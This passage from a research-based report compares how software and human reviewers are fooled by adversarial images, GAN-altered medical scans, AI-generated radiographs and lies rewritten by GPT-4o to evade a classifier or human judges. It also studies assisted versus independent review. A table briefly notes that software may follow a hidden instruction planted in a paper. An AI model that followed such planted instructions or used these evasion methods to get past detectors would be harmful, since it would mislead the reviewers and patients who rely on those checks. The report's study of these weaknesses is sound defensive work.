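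Seals give physical protection of this kind. According to Sandia National Laboratories, safeguards depend heavily on being sure that nothing has changed between inspections. If an inspector measures the material in a container, seals it and later finds the seal intact, she can avoid repeating a slow and complicated measurement. An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the container where it was sealed. It cannot correct a mistake in the first measurement or rule out an opening cut elsewhere, and its value depends on how well it resists skilled copying.

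Power companies face a similar problem with data from many remote sensors. *Digital data provenance for the power grid* (Sebastian Cardenas, Gourisetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a small laboratory test of a system that keeps a verifiable record of where data came from. The system was used to protect an energy management system against the sequence of attacks seen on Ukraine's grid in 2016. *Data-driven Real-time Data Authentication in Wide-Area Energy Infrastructure Sensor Networks* (Liu and Yin) identifies a sensor's location from patterns in its readings. This could expose data from the wrong place, but an old recording from the right sensor would presumably contain the right pattern and escape detection.

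Banks and other issuers can mark a document before sending it out. With *VeriOrigin* (2026), the issuer adds an invisible watermark to the whole page, and software later looks for areas where an edit has disturbed it. On 100 forged documents, in which the false area typically covered less than 1% of the page, the method had an F1 score of 0.955, where 1 means the software marked all of the false area and nothing else. Saving the page as a JPEG at quality 90, a fairly mild compression, reduced the score to 0.319, and quality 70 reduced it to 0.139. This is a serious weakness if customers submit phone photographs or compressed scans. The method also cannot find edits in documents that the issuer never marked.

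Someone can get a false image past a signature check by photographing it with an untampered camera that signs its files. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026), a test set for detecting this, contains 497 photographs of real receipts and 804 pictures of receipts shown on screens. If the camera had signed its files, every picture in both groups would have a valid signature. An insurer could expose an invented purchase by comparing the receipt with the shop's own record of the sale, unless the shop was part of the fraud.

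## What do people notice that machines miss, and what fools both?

An inspector looking at a photograph of a cask with a faint adversarial pattern over it will normally still see a cask. Human review can therefore catch many attacks on image classifiers, as long as the patterns don't mislead people too. It offers less protection when the attacker changes something that people also rely on, such as a tumour in a medical scan.

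### Can adversarial patterns mislead people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether patterns added to pictures to fool image-recognition networks also fool people. They designed each pattern to fool ten networks at once, because such patterns transfer better to other networks, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The patterns changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, enough to be visible on the screen.

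A strong pattern might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also showed pictures with the pattern turned upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one. In another test, neither answer was correct, as when participants saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the animal the pattern was designed to suggest more often than chance.

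*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives a clearer measure of the effect. It reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each task. Compared with the inverted pattern, the upright pattern raised people's error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.66, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The patterns had a much larger effect on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to design them, fooling these networks 57% to 89% of the time.

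When about 50 other people judged cats and dogs without a time limit, their error rate was 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with the inverted one. But Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern this strong may simply cover important parts of the animal, so they ran three experiments with much fainter patterns, no time limit and nearly 1,200 people. Participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

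With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people in that experiment chose the version altered towards the class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (d = 0.18). A network that was not used to design the patterns chose it 85.3% of the time. If the remaining choices were guesses, the pattern determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

This is a small bias rather than an outright error, and it shows up because the omelette gives people no good reason to prefer either version. When people saw single pictures and were asked what was in them, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. An inspector looking for a cask is doing this second kind of task. The bias could matter more for impressions than for identification. Both teams raise the possibility of making a politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

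### Can people guess the machine's mistake?

Reviewers might recognise an attack more easily if they could guess what the software mistook an image for. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people. Participants saw images that networks had misclassified and, in most cases, were asked to guess the network's answer. One set contained 48 patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the network's label and one random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When people had to say what each image was, choosing from 48 labels, 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

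That 90% is less impressive than it sounds because matching the network on 2 of the 48 images was enough to count as agreement, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images on average, compared with 2% for guessing. In the two experiments that used all 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images or more. For three-dimensional objects made by the same method as the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, average agreement was 59.6%, with 50% expected by chance.

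Dujmović and colleagues also changed the alternative labels. For an image of a fluorescent orange curve, which the network had labelled a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. When the alternatives fit the image's obvious features in this way, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People had apparently been using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels.

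People can sometimes see a resemblance when someone tells them what to look for, but a reviewer usually won't know which wrong label an attacker wanted. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. They also doubt that people could see the target class in the faintest patterns.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

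A radiologist may notice that the software's diagnosis does not match the image. An attacker can prevent this by changing the visible signs of disease in the image. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested such changes on 4,346 mammogram images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer.

The team first trained a model to distinguish cancer images from normal ones. They then made fakes with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One generator added cancerous-looking tissue to normal images, and another removed it from images that showed cancer. The table covers only the test images.

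| Change | Originals the model classified correctly | Fakes of these that changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The overall 69.1% mostly reflects inserted cancers, which made up seven-eighths of the cases. Removing a cancer worked nearly every time and is probably more dangerous, because a patient may go untreated. Results at a lower image resolution were similar, at 88.4% for removal and 66.7% for insertion. However, the model missed 30 of the 74 real cancer cases to begin with, and it may have been only slightly confident about many of the others.

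A better diagnostic model would not necessarily resist this attack. The model's AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the fakes, counting an answer on a fake as correct if it matched what the image was meant to show. The fakes were thus clearer examples of cancer and of healthy tissue than the real images were. As with a mask at a face check, the software often correctly identified what the fake picture showed.

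Zhou and colleagues then asked five radiologists specialising in breast imaging to label images as real, not real or unsure. They did this in five sessions:

1. The radiologists looked at 100 real images, knowing that they were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them fake.
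4. For training, they studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its fake version and the difference between the two. Nobody explained the changes.
5. They judged 440 new images, again about half of them fake.

| Radiologist (experience) | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after training | Real images recognised, no fakes present | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
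|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 30% | 89% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 60% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 51% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 70% | 60% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 27% | 53% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, but these figures don't include their errors on real images. Radiologist 5 identified 44% of the fakes but also failed to recognise 39% of the real images, which is little better than guessing. Taking more time did not help. Radiologist 5 spent 136 minutes on the third session, while Radiologist 4, who did best, spent 51.

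The average results barely support the researchers' conclusion that training showed promise. The share of fakes identified rose from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images recognised fell from 83% to 78%. Radiologist 3 clearly improved. Radiologist 2 found more fakes but rejected more real images, and Radiologist 5 got worse at finding fakes. A course with explanations might work better than showing examples without comment.

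The second session is closest to ordinary practice, where almost every image is real. There, Radiologist 4 called 40% of the real images fake, but after fakes appeared in the third session she recognised 94% of the real ones as real. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing fakes helped the radiologists learn what real images looked like. Radiologists in a hospital with very few fakes would have little chance to learn this, and no hospital could investigate 40% of its mammograms as possible fakes.

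### How many fakes would fool both?

If the model's mistakes and a radiologist's mistakes were independent, the share of fakes that passed both would be the product of the two rates:

share that passes both = share that fools the model × share that the radiologist misses

The best radiologist missed 29% of the fakes before training, and the worst missed 71%. The share is therefore between 69.1% × 29% = 20% and 69.1% × 71% = 49%. For removed cancers, the radiologists identified between 24% and 68% of the fakes, so the share is between 31% and 73%.

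These numbers are only an illustration, because the radiologists judged whether images were authentic and did not make a diagnosis. A radiologist who accepts an image as real might still decide that an inserted lump is harmless. But someone looking for cancer may be less likely to notice a forgery than someone told to judge authenticity. Radiologists also normally have the patient's notes and earlier images, which could expose a change.

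The model's mistakes and the radiologists' mistakes are probably not independent either. A crude fake may both look odd to a radiologist and fail to change the model's diagnosis. More of the fakes would then fool both or neither than if the mistakes were independent. If we don't assume independence, 0% to 29% of the fakes could fool both the model and the best radiologist, and 40% to 69% could fool both the model and the least successful one. Zhou and colleagues did not report which fakes fooled both.

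*CT-GAN* (2019) provides more direct evidence, because radiologists made diagnoses. The researchers used GANs to add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it, then gave three radiologists 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had an added tumour, and declared 94% of patients healthy when a tumour had been removed from their scans. A leading screening model misdiagnosed every tampered patient, so these percentages are also the rates at which the radiologists and the model were both fooled.

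This is much worse than the mammogram calculation suggests. Three radiologists and 70 tampered scans are too few to give a precise rate, and the images and generators also differed. Still, the comparison suggests that tests in which people are told to look for forgeries overstate how well they would catch them while busy making diagnoses.

### Chest radiographs from public image generators

Both medical teams had trained their own generators. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used two general image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The models generated 1,280 chest radiographs showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. For half of them, the models received only a text description based on a real radiology report. For the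 other half, they also received a real, normal radiograph and added the disease to it.

Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged these images and 320 real ones without knowing how many were synthetic. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones synthetic.

| Generator | Identified when made from text alone | Identified when made from a normal radiograph |
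|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both | 56.1% | 34.0% |

Fakes made by editing a real radiograph are more convincing because the model can keep the patient's anatomy and the texture of the image. Such edits are also more worrying, since someone could add a disease to their own radiograph and use it in an insurance claim. The radiologists identified synthetic collapsed lungs most easily, at 55.2%, perhaps because the models had trouble drawing the thin line at the edge of the lung. They seldom agreed about which edited radiographs were synthetic.

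Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the edited radiographs that he or she had missed, each beside a real one with the disease. The radiologists picked the synthetic image 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the missed images therefore contained visible flaws that the radiologists noticed only with a real image for comparison. A clinic would seldom have a matching image, although an older radiograph of the same patient might help.

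The detection rates are in the same range as those for mammograms, but they would be less useful in practice than they look. Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, which may have made the radiologists more suspicious. If only 1% of radiographs were synthetic and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 6% of the images the radiologists flagged would be synthetic. Wang and colleagues did not test a diagnostic model or ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so their study does not show how many of these images would fool both a model and a radiologist.

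### Lies rewritten for a particular judge

An attacker using text may have to choose between fooling a human reader and fooling a machine. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested people and software on 505 accounts of personal events, 262 of them invented. In the main experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the invented accounts to fool either human judges or a classifier. For the human judges, the researchers told GPT-4o that readers take detail as a sign of truth. For the classifier, they told GPT-4o which words the classifier relied on most and how truthful the classifier had rated the original account.

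The classifier counted words and short phrases and ignored their order. The human judges rated how detailed each account was, because people who judge honesty directly usually do no better than chance. In the table, d is positive if people rated true accounts as more detailed than invented ones. The figures for original accounts come from an earlier experiment in the same study.

| Invented accounts | People (d) | Classifier's accuracy |
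|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten for people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten for the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each kind of rewriting reduced its intended judge's accuracy to chance and had almost no effect on the other's, presumably because the two judges used different clues. Time words such as "ago" were important to the classifier, but adding them does not make a story much more detailed. Extra detail about a place or a person may not include the words that the classifier counts.

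This is only weak support for using a person and a classifier together, because the remaining judge was weak. When the rewriting targeted the classifier, people rated a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie only about 61% of the time. The researchers also did not test rewriting that targeted both judges. Nothing obvious prevents a liar from asking for more detail and the right words in the same request, much as image attacks can target a classifier and a detector in one search.

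Kleinberg and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that rewriting is ineffective unless it matches its target. In the earlier experiment, they told GPT-4-turbo to make the lies sound true to people, without saying how. The accuracy of a more advanced classifier, built on a language model, fell from 78% to 71%. The true accounts had not changed, so almost all of the loss came from the lies, and the share of lies the classifier missed rose from 20% to 35%. People who judged honesty directly rated the rewritten lies as slightly more truthful than the true accounts (d = −0.25).

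In the main experiment, both judges also failed to make good use of length as a clue. The true accounts averaged about 360 words, while the rewritten lies averaged 242 when aimed at people and 215 when aimed at the classifier. A rule that labeled longer accounts as true would probably have done better than either judge, but it would soon stop working because a liar could ask for a longer version.

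### Where the blind spots differ

The table compares software with a person who actually examines the item. It assumes ordinary review software without a special detector.

| Deception | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over an unchanged picture | Often gives the wrong label | Usually identifies the object correctly |
| Printed patch or sign in a scene | May misread the scene or follow the sign | Can see it, but may think it harmless |
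| Hidden instruction in a paper | May follow it | Cannot see it, but is not influenced by it |
| Edited bank statement | Reads the false text as genuine | Rarely identifies the edit |
| Realistic tumour added to or removed from a scan | Usually gives the wrong diagnosis | Usually gives the wrong diagnosis |
| Lie rewritten for a classifier | No better than chance | Slightly better than chance |
| Lie rewritten for people | Somewhat better than chance | No better than chance |

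People do best when the deception leaves the meaning of the item unchanged. For example, a cask with a faint pattern added is still a cask, so a person can correct the software's label without noticing the pattern or knowing how the attack works.

Specialized software does better than people when the evidence is too small to see or too tedious to check, such as a one-step change in brightness in a CT scan or mismatched account numbers across a loan application. But someone has to anticipate the deception and add the right check.

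Changing the content itself can fool both people and software, because the software's answer then agrees with what the person sees. Exposing such a change may require evidence from outside the item, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy. A tumour added to a scan will often lead to further tests, which could show there is no cancer. If an attacker removes a tumour, neither the scan nor the software's result gives the radiologist a reason to order those tests.

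## Does adding a human reviewer reduce the deception that gets through?

People and software often fail on different items, so a person working with the software could in principle catch much of what it misses. Most experiments on this use assisted review, in which a person sees the software's output and then decides. The person can correct the software's mistakes, but in several experiments people rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

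### Overruling a lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, asked people online to describe their most important activity outside work in the coming week. Some participants described their own plans. The others each received an activity from someone else's week and pretended it was theirs. The researchers collected 1,640 usable statements, trained software on four-fifths of them using 93 measures of word use, and kept the rest for testing.

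Another 586 people rated 325 of the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive) and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group's slider started at the midpoint, and they saw nothing from the software. The second group's slider started at the software's score, and they could move it anywhere. The third group's slider also started at the software's score, but they could move it by at most 10 points. For each statement, the researchers averaged about three ratings.

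| Who decided | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People free to overrule the software | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

On its own, the software missed 24% of the lies. When people could overrule it, 75% of the lies got through, about as many as when people never saw its score. With the 10-point limit, overall accuracy was almost the same as the software's alone, but misses rose from 24% to 40% and false alarms fell from 40% to 26%. A border agency using this arrangement instead of the software alone would question fewer honest travellers but let more liars through.

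Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the damage to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are telling the truth. Their participants mostly moved the slider towards "truthful". When they could move it freely, they moved it almost twice as far for lies as for truths. However, the software's scores had set the slider further from "truthful" for lies on average, so anyone who ignored the starting point would also have moved it further for lies.

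Truth bias can explain why people made more misses than false alarms, but not why their accuracy fell to chance. If people had lowered every score by the same amount, lies would still have scored higher than truths as often as before, and the AUC would not have changed. With the 10-point limit, the AUC barely changed, at 0.74 compared with 0.75 for the software. When people could overrule the software freely, the AUC fell to 0.49, so no threshold would have made their ratings useful. They apparently couldn't tell lies from truths, and Kleinberg and Verschuere accept that the task may be too hard for people.

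However, the judges saw statements that were typically about 50 words long, knew nothing about the writers' lives, and weren't told which clues are useful. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research in which people who judged honesty directly were 50–52% accurate, while those who rated only an account's level of detail reached 65–70%. Reviewers told to rate only detail might do less harm.

### When does overruling help?

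On a yes-or-no question, overruling a right answer creates a mistake and overruling a wrong answer removes one. Suppose the software is right with probability a, and a person overrules a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The person improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) · w > a · r

If software is right 69% of the time, human reviewers improve its accuracy only if they overrule its wrong answers at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they overrule its right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate has to be more than 19 times as high, because there are many more right answers that reviewers could mistakenly overrule.

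In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, participants with full freedom to overrule the software reversed 114 of its 215 right answers (53%) and 51 of its 95 wrong ones (54%). Whether they overruled it had essentially nothing to do with whether it was wrong. With the 10-point limit, they reversed 28 of 221 right answers (13%) and 23 of 100 wrong ones (23%). They were therefore 1.8 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, which explains why accuracy fell only slightly.

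Asking people about only the statements that were difficult for the software would not have helped. On 180 statements with scores near the middle, the software was right 62% of the time. People were right 55% of the time when they could overrule it and 59% with the limit.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers to train and test software, which classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Groups of 80 people then judged the test reviews, each group with a different kind of help.

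| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The software's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label, with the software's most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the software was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The software clearly helped people here, but even the best group was 12 points less accurate than the software alone, so these results don't contradict Kleinberg and Verschuere's. Lai and Tan studied whether software improves people's decisions. Someone deciding whether to add a reviewer to existing software needs to know whether people improve the software's decisions, which is what Kleinberg and Verschuere studied.

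People who saw the highlighted words followed the software's label 78.7% of the time. That figure and their accuracy together imply that they rejected about 21% of its correct labels and 26% of its wrong ones. To improve on software that is 87% accurate, they would have had to reject wrong labels at nearly seven times the rate they rejected correct ones.

Their trust also depended on things that should not have mattered. Highlighting random words made people follow the software more often than showing the label alone did. Falsely telling them that it was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, also made them follow it more often, but this effect disappeared when they were also told that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". An explanation or an accuracy figure can therefore reduce under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, without helping people recognise bad advice. It may even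 increase over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong output.

The 87% is probably too high for other kinds of lies. Kleinberg and Verschuere point out that the writers of fake hotel reviews have usually never seen the hotel, so software may detect their lack of knowledge instead of their dishonesty. They also describe a 2019 study by Harris in which people with software were 95.1% accurate on hotel reviews, compared with 94.9% for the best software alone.

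### Targets that the software does not mark

People are much better at finding objects in pictures than at detecting lies, so human reviewers should help more with images. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues tested this at Sandia in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), using a standard search task. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants had to decide whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had crossbars slightly off centre. A target appeared in 60% of the images.

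The researchers simulated the software. They drew a box around a letter, told participants that a machine learning model had drawn it, and controlled how often the output was wrong. An error could be a box around the wrong letter, a target with no box, or both in the same image.

Without boxes, people were right 80.2% of the time and found about 74% of the targets. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues on what such experiments mean for nuclear safeguards, puts unaided accuracy at 79%. People were more accurate with the simulated output than without it, even when it was right only half the time, and their accuracy rose as the output improved. Part of that gain may come from a change in participants, because many people in the unaided experiment had clicked at random and the researchers then recruited only workers with a good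 record for the next one.

When the simulated software correctly marked a target with a box, people almost always agreed with it. But when the software missed a target, they were less likely to find it than people who had no help. Their accuracy on images with missed targets was below 70% at every level of software accuracy. Gastelum and colleagues report that people often failed to find more than half of the targets that the software had not marked correctly. Differences between the participants probably do not explain this harm, because the group that did worse was the more carefully selected one.

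People corrected false alarms far more easily, because they only had to look at the letter in the box. They were nearly always right until the simulated software reached 95% accuracy, when they began to accept some of the wrong boxes too. Matzen and colleagues suggest that people had become complacent after seeing so many correct boxes.

A missed target takes more work to catch than a false alarm, because the reviewer has to search the whole image without any sign that something is wrong. Human review therefore tends to remove more of the software's false alarms than its misses, so misses make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Misses are usually the worse error for anyone trying to stop deception.

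The average miss rate can still be low. At 95% accuracy, the simulated software failed to mark 4 of 72 targets correctly. If people found half of those and nearly all of the marked ones, they would miss about 3% of all targets, compared with 26% without the software. But an attacker who can keep the software from marking his item raises its chance of getting past the reviewer from about 26% to 50%.

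Warning people that software is imperfect may not be enough to prevent this, since every participant who saw boxes had received that warning. Their beliefs about its accuracy did seem to matter. Among people whose simulated software was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. The cause could also run the other way, because people who miss the software's errors will think it makes fewer of them.

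More specific instructions helped somewhat. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that images without a target were the most important to classify correctly. These participants found more of the targets the software had missed, probably because the instruction drew their attention to images without a box.

The same problem occurs outside the laboratory task. Matzen and colleagues cite research which found that mammogram readers using software that marks possible cancers are very likely to miss a cancer the software has not marked. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions* (2023) likewise found that accurate suggestions can improve analysts' decisions about classified documents, but inaccurate ones may worsen them.

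### Novices, experts and thresholds

Sandia's researchers repeated the search task with photographs of cooling towers, using simulated software that was right 80% of the time. Online participants, whom the researchers treated as novices, benefited greatly when the software correctly marked a tower. When the software was wrong, they did worse than with no help.

Unlike in the letter task, false alarms misled these novices too. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to expertise. Anyone can check whether a letter is a T, but someone who doesn't know what a hyperboloid cooling tower looks like may accept a box that wrongly marks a smokestack as one. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, by the same group, adds that novices relied on the software more than experts did for the most difficult pictures.

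A few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia also did the task. Correct output helped them, and they did no worse with wrong output than without help. This is encouraging for safeguards, but the case study was small and the software made a mistake in one picture out of five. Experts who saw one mistake in a thousand pictures might become less watchful. Gastelum and colleagues also expect inspectors to sometimes review unfamiliar equipment, and they may then behave more like novices.

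*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* recommends lowering the software's threshold, so that it produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Users correct false alarms more easily than misses. An inspector who is unsure about a flagged item can also ask a colleague, which won't happen if neither the software nor the inspector has noticed the object.

The researchers acknowledge that the advice has limits. People start to ignore alarms when too many are false. Matzen and colleagues cite experiments in which frequent false alarms did more harm than misses, because participants had another task to do and checking every alert slowed them down. In safeguards, where real targets may be extremely rare, even a modest false-alarm rate could have this effect. A lower threshold also makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can try to push the score down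 further.

### A false alert in the wrong place

Software can also draw attention to a harmless object while the real target is elsewhere in the same picture. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 112 professional airport screeners and analysed results from 99 of them. The screeners had 15 seconds to check each realistic X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of the other bags.

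The researchers varied which bags had these false alarms. One group of screeners saw them only on bags with nothing prohibited inside. Another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but with the mark in the wrong place. A third group saw an equal mix of both.

Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when some of the marks were misleading in this way. There was no such clear effect for guns, which are easier to recognise, and all three groups found 90–93% of the bombs. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misleading mark may cause screeners to stop searching too soon.

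The average may understate the harm on images with misleading marks. In the group that saw only misleading marks, half of the knife images had one. If the marks had no effect on the other half, an 8-point drop overall would mean a drop of about 16 points on the marked images. But the mixed group did about equally badly with half as many misleading marks, so the number of marks can't be the only cause. Huegli and colleagues think screeners who saw only misleading marks learned to search the rest of the bag whenever a mark turned out to be wrong.

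The screeners did not trust the software blindly. They recognised many of the wrong marks and followed correct marks far more often than incorrect ones. Huegli and colleagues still recommend sending every bag with an explosives alert to a second search, which would stop screeners from dismissing these alerts. Screeners would continue to look for all three kinds of weapon in case the software had missed one.

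### Rare targets and second looks

Even without software, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe explain in *Errors in visual search* that people then stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report something. Half of the images in a typical experiment contain a target, but only 3 or 4 in 1,000 breast cancer screening examinations show cancer.

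Airports try to counteract this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. These pictures and covert tests together raise the share of images that contain a target to about 2–4%. The share was 24% in Huegli and colleagues' experiment, and they expect that misleading marks would do more harm at a working checkpoint. In Sandia's experiment it was 60%, which is even less realistic. Both experiments probably make human review look better than it would be where deception is rare.

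Better software may also make a reviewer's targets rarer, because a reviewer who mainly checks its output is looking for its mistakes. Matzen and colleagues compare their participants' increasing failure to notice errors with people's known tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

A second look helps only if the mistakes are partly random. Li and colleagues tested this by showing people the same images twice. If someone misses 10% of the targets each time and the mistakes are random, they will miss only 1% (10% × 10%) both times. If they always miss the same targets, they will miss 10% both times.

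When the letters were clear and white on a plain grey background, the mistakes were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was noisy, some mistakes were repeatable, and there were more of them when the target was faint. Li and colleagues then tried prompts that guided people's attention around the image. Prompts based on the positions of all the letters reduced the repeatable mistakes, but prompts that ignored those positions had no effect.

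Someone who deliberately hides something will try to cause mistakes that an inspector would make every time. Asking the same inspector to look again would then achieve little, though directing their attention to every object in the scene, without judging which ones matter, may still help.

### Comparing the team with its better member

These experiments fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which can be read like Cohen's d.

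On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
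|---|---|---|---|
| Identify fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have used the AI's answers selectively in the bird task, because simply averaging the two judges' accuracy would have given a figure between 73% and 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust their own judgement. Explanations and confidence scores did not significantly improve the combined results.

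The averages cover many kinds of tasks and vary widely, and only a small part of the evidence concerns deception. Most of the experiments measured overall performance rather than misses. If software misses 30% of deceptive items and a reviewer cuts this to 20% by raising many false alarms, overall accuracy may fall even though less deception gets through. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment with the 10-point limit, by contrast, accuracy hardly changed but many more lies got through.

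In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so their results provide little evidence about other ways of combining human and AI judgements.

### Keeping the judgements independent

In parallel review, people and software judge the same items independently before anyone combines the results, so the software can't influence where people look or what they believe. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a version in which one person and the software each give an answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

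The researchers recombined more than 41,000 decisions from existing studies instead of running new experiments with this arrangement. The decisions covered ten sets of cases, including skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Independent judgements were more accurate than assisted review on all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

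The difference came from cases where the first person and the software disagreed. In assisted review, people tended to keep their own first answer, and they accepted the software's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. The independent second person agreed with the software in 71% of such cases.

But when the software was wrong and the first person was right, people in assisted review kept the right answer 80% of the time. The second person chose it 47% of the time, presumably because cases that mislead software are often difficult for people too. Overall, the independent method was about 10 points better than assisted review when the software was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. It did better in total because the software was right 77% of the time. If those differences stayed the same, the independent method would do worse than assisted review once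 the software's accuracy fell below about 53%.

The method also requires more work, because the second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more people. Berger and colleagues suggest that organisations reserve their best experts for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

Independence does not solve the problem of a weak human reviewer. If people are right with probability p and the software with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the method is

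p·a + p²·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·a·p

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the software are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the software is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With Lai and Tan's figures of 51% for people and 87% for software, the formula gives about 69%. That is below both the software alone and the 74.6% that people reached when they saw the label and the software's accuracy. All three comparisons in which the method did worse than assisted review with explanations came from these hotel reviews.

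### When an attacker causes the software's mistakes

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary or simulated mistakes. Researchers produced the boxes at Sandia and the marks on the X-ray images. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants and the writers of the fake hotel reviews were trying to deceive, but they had no chance to study the software and adapt to it.

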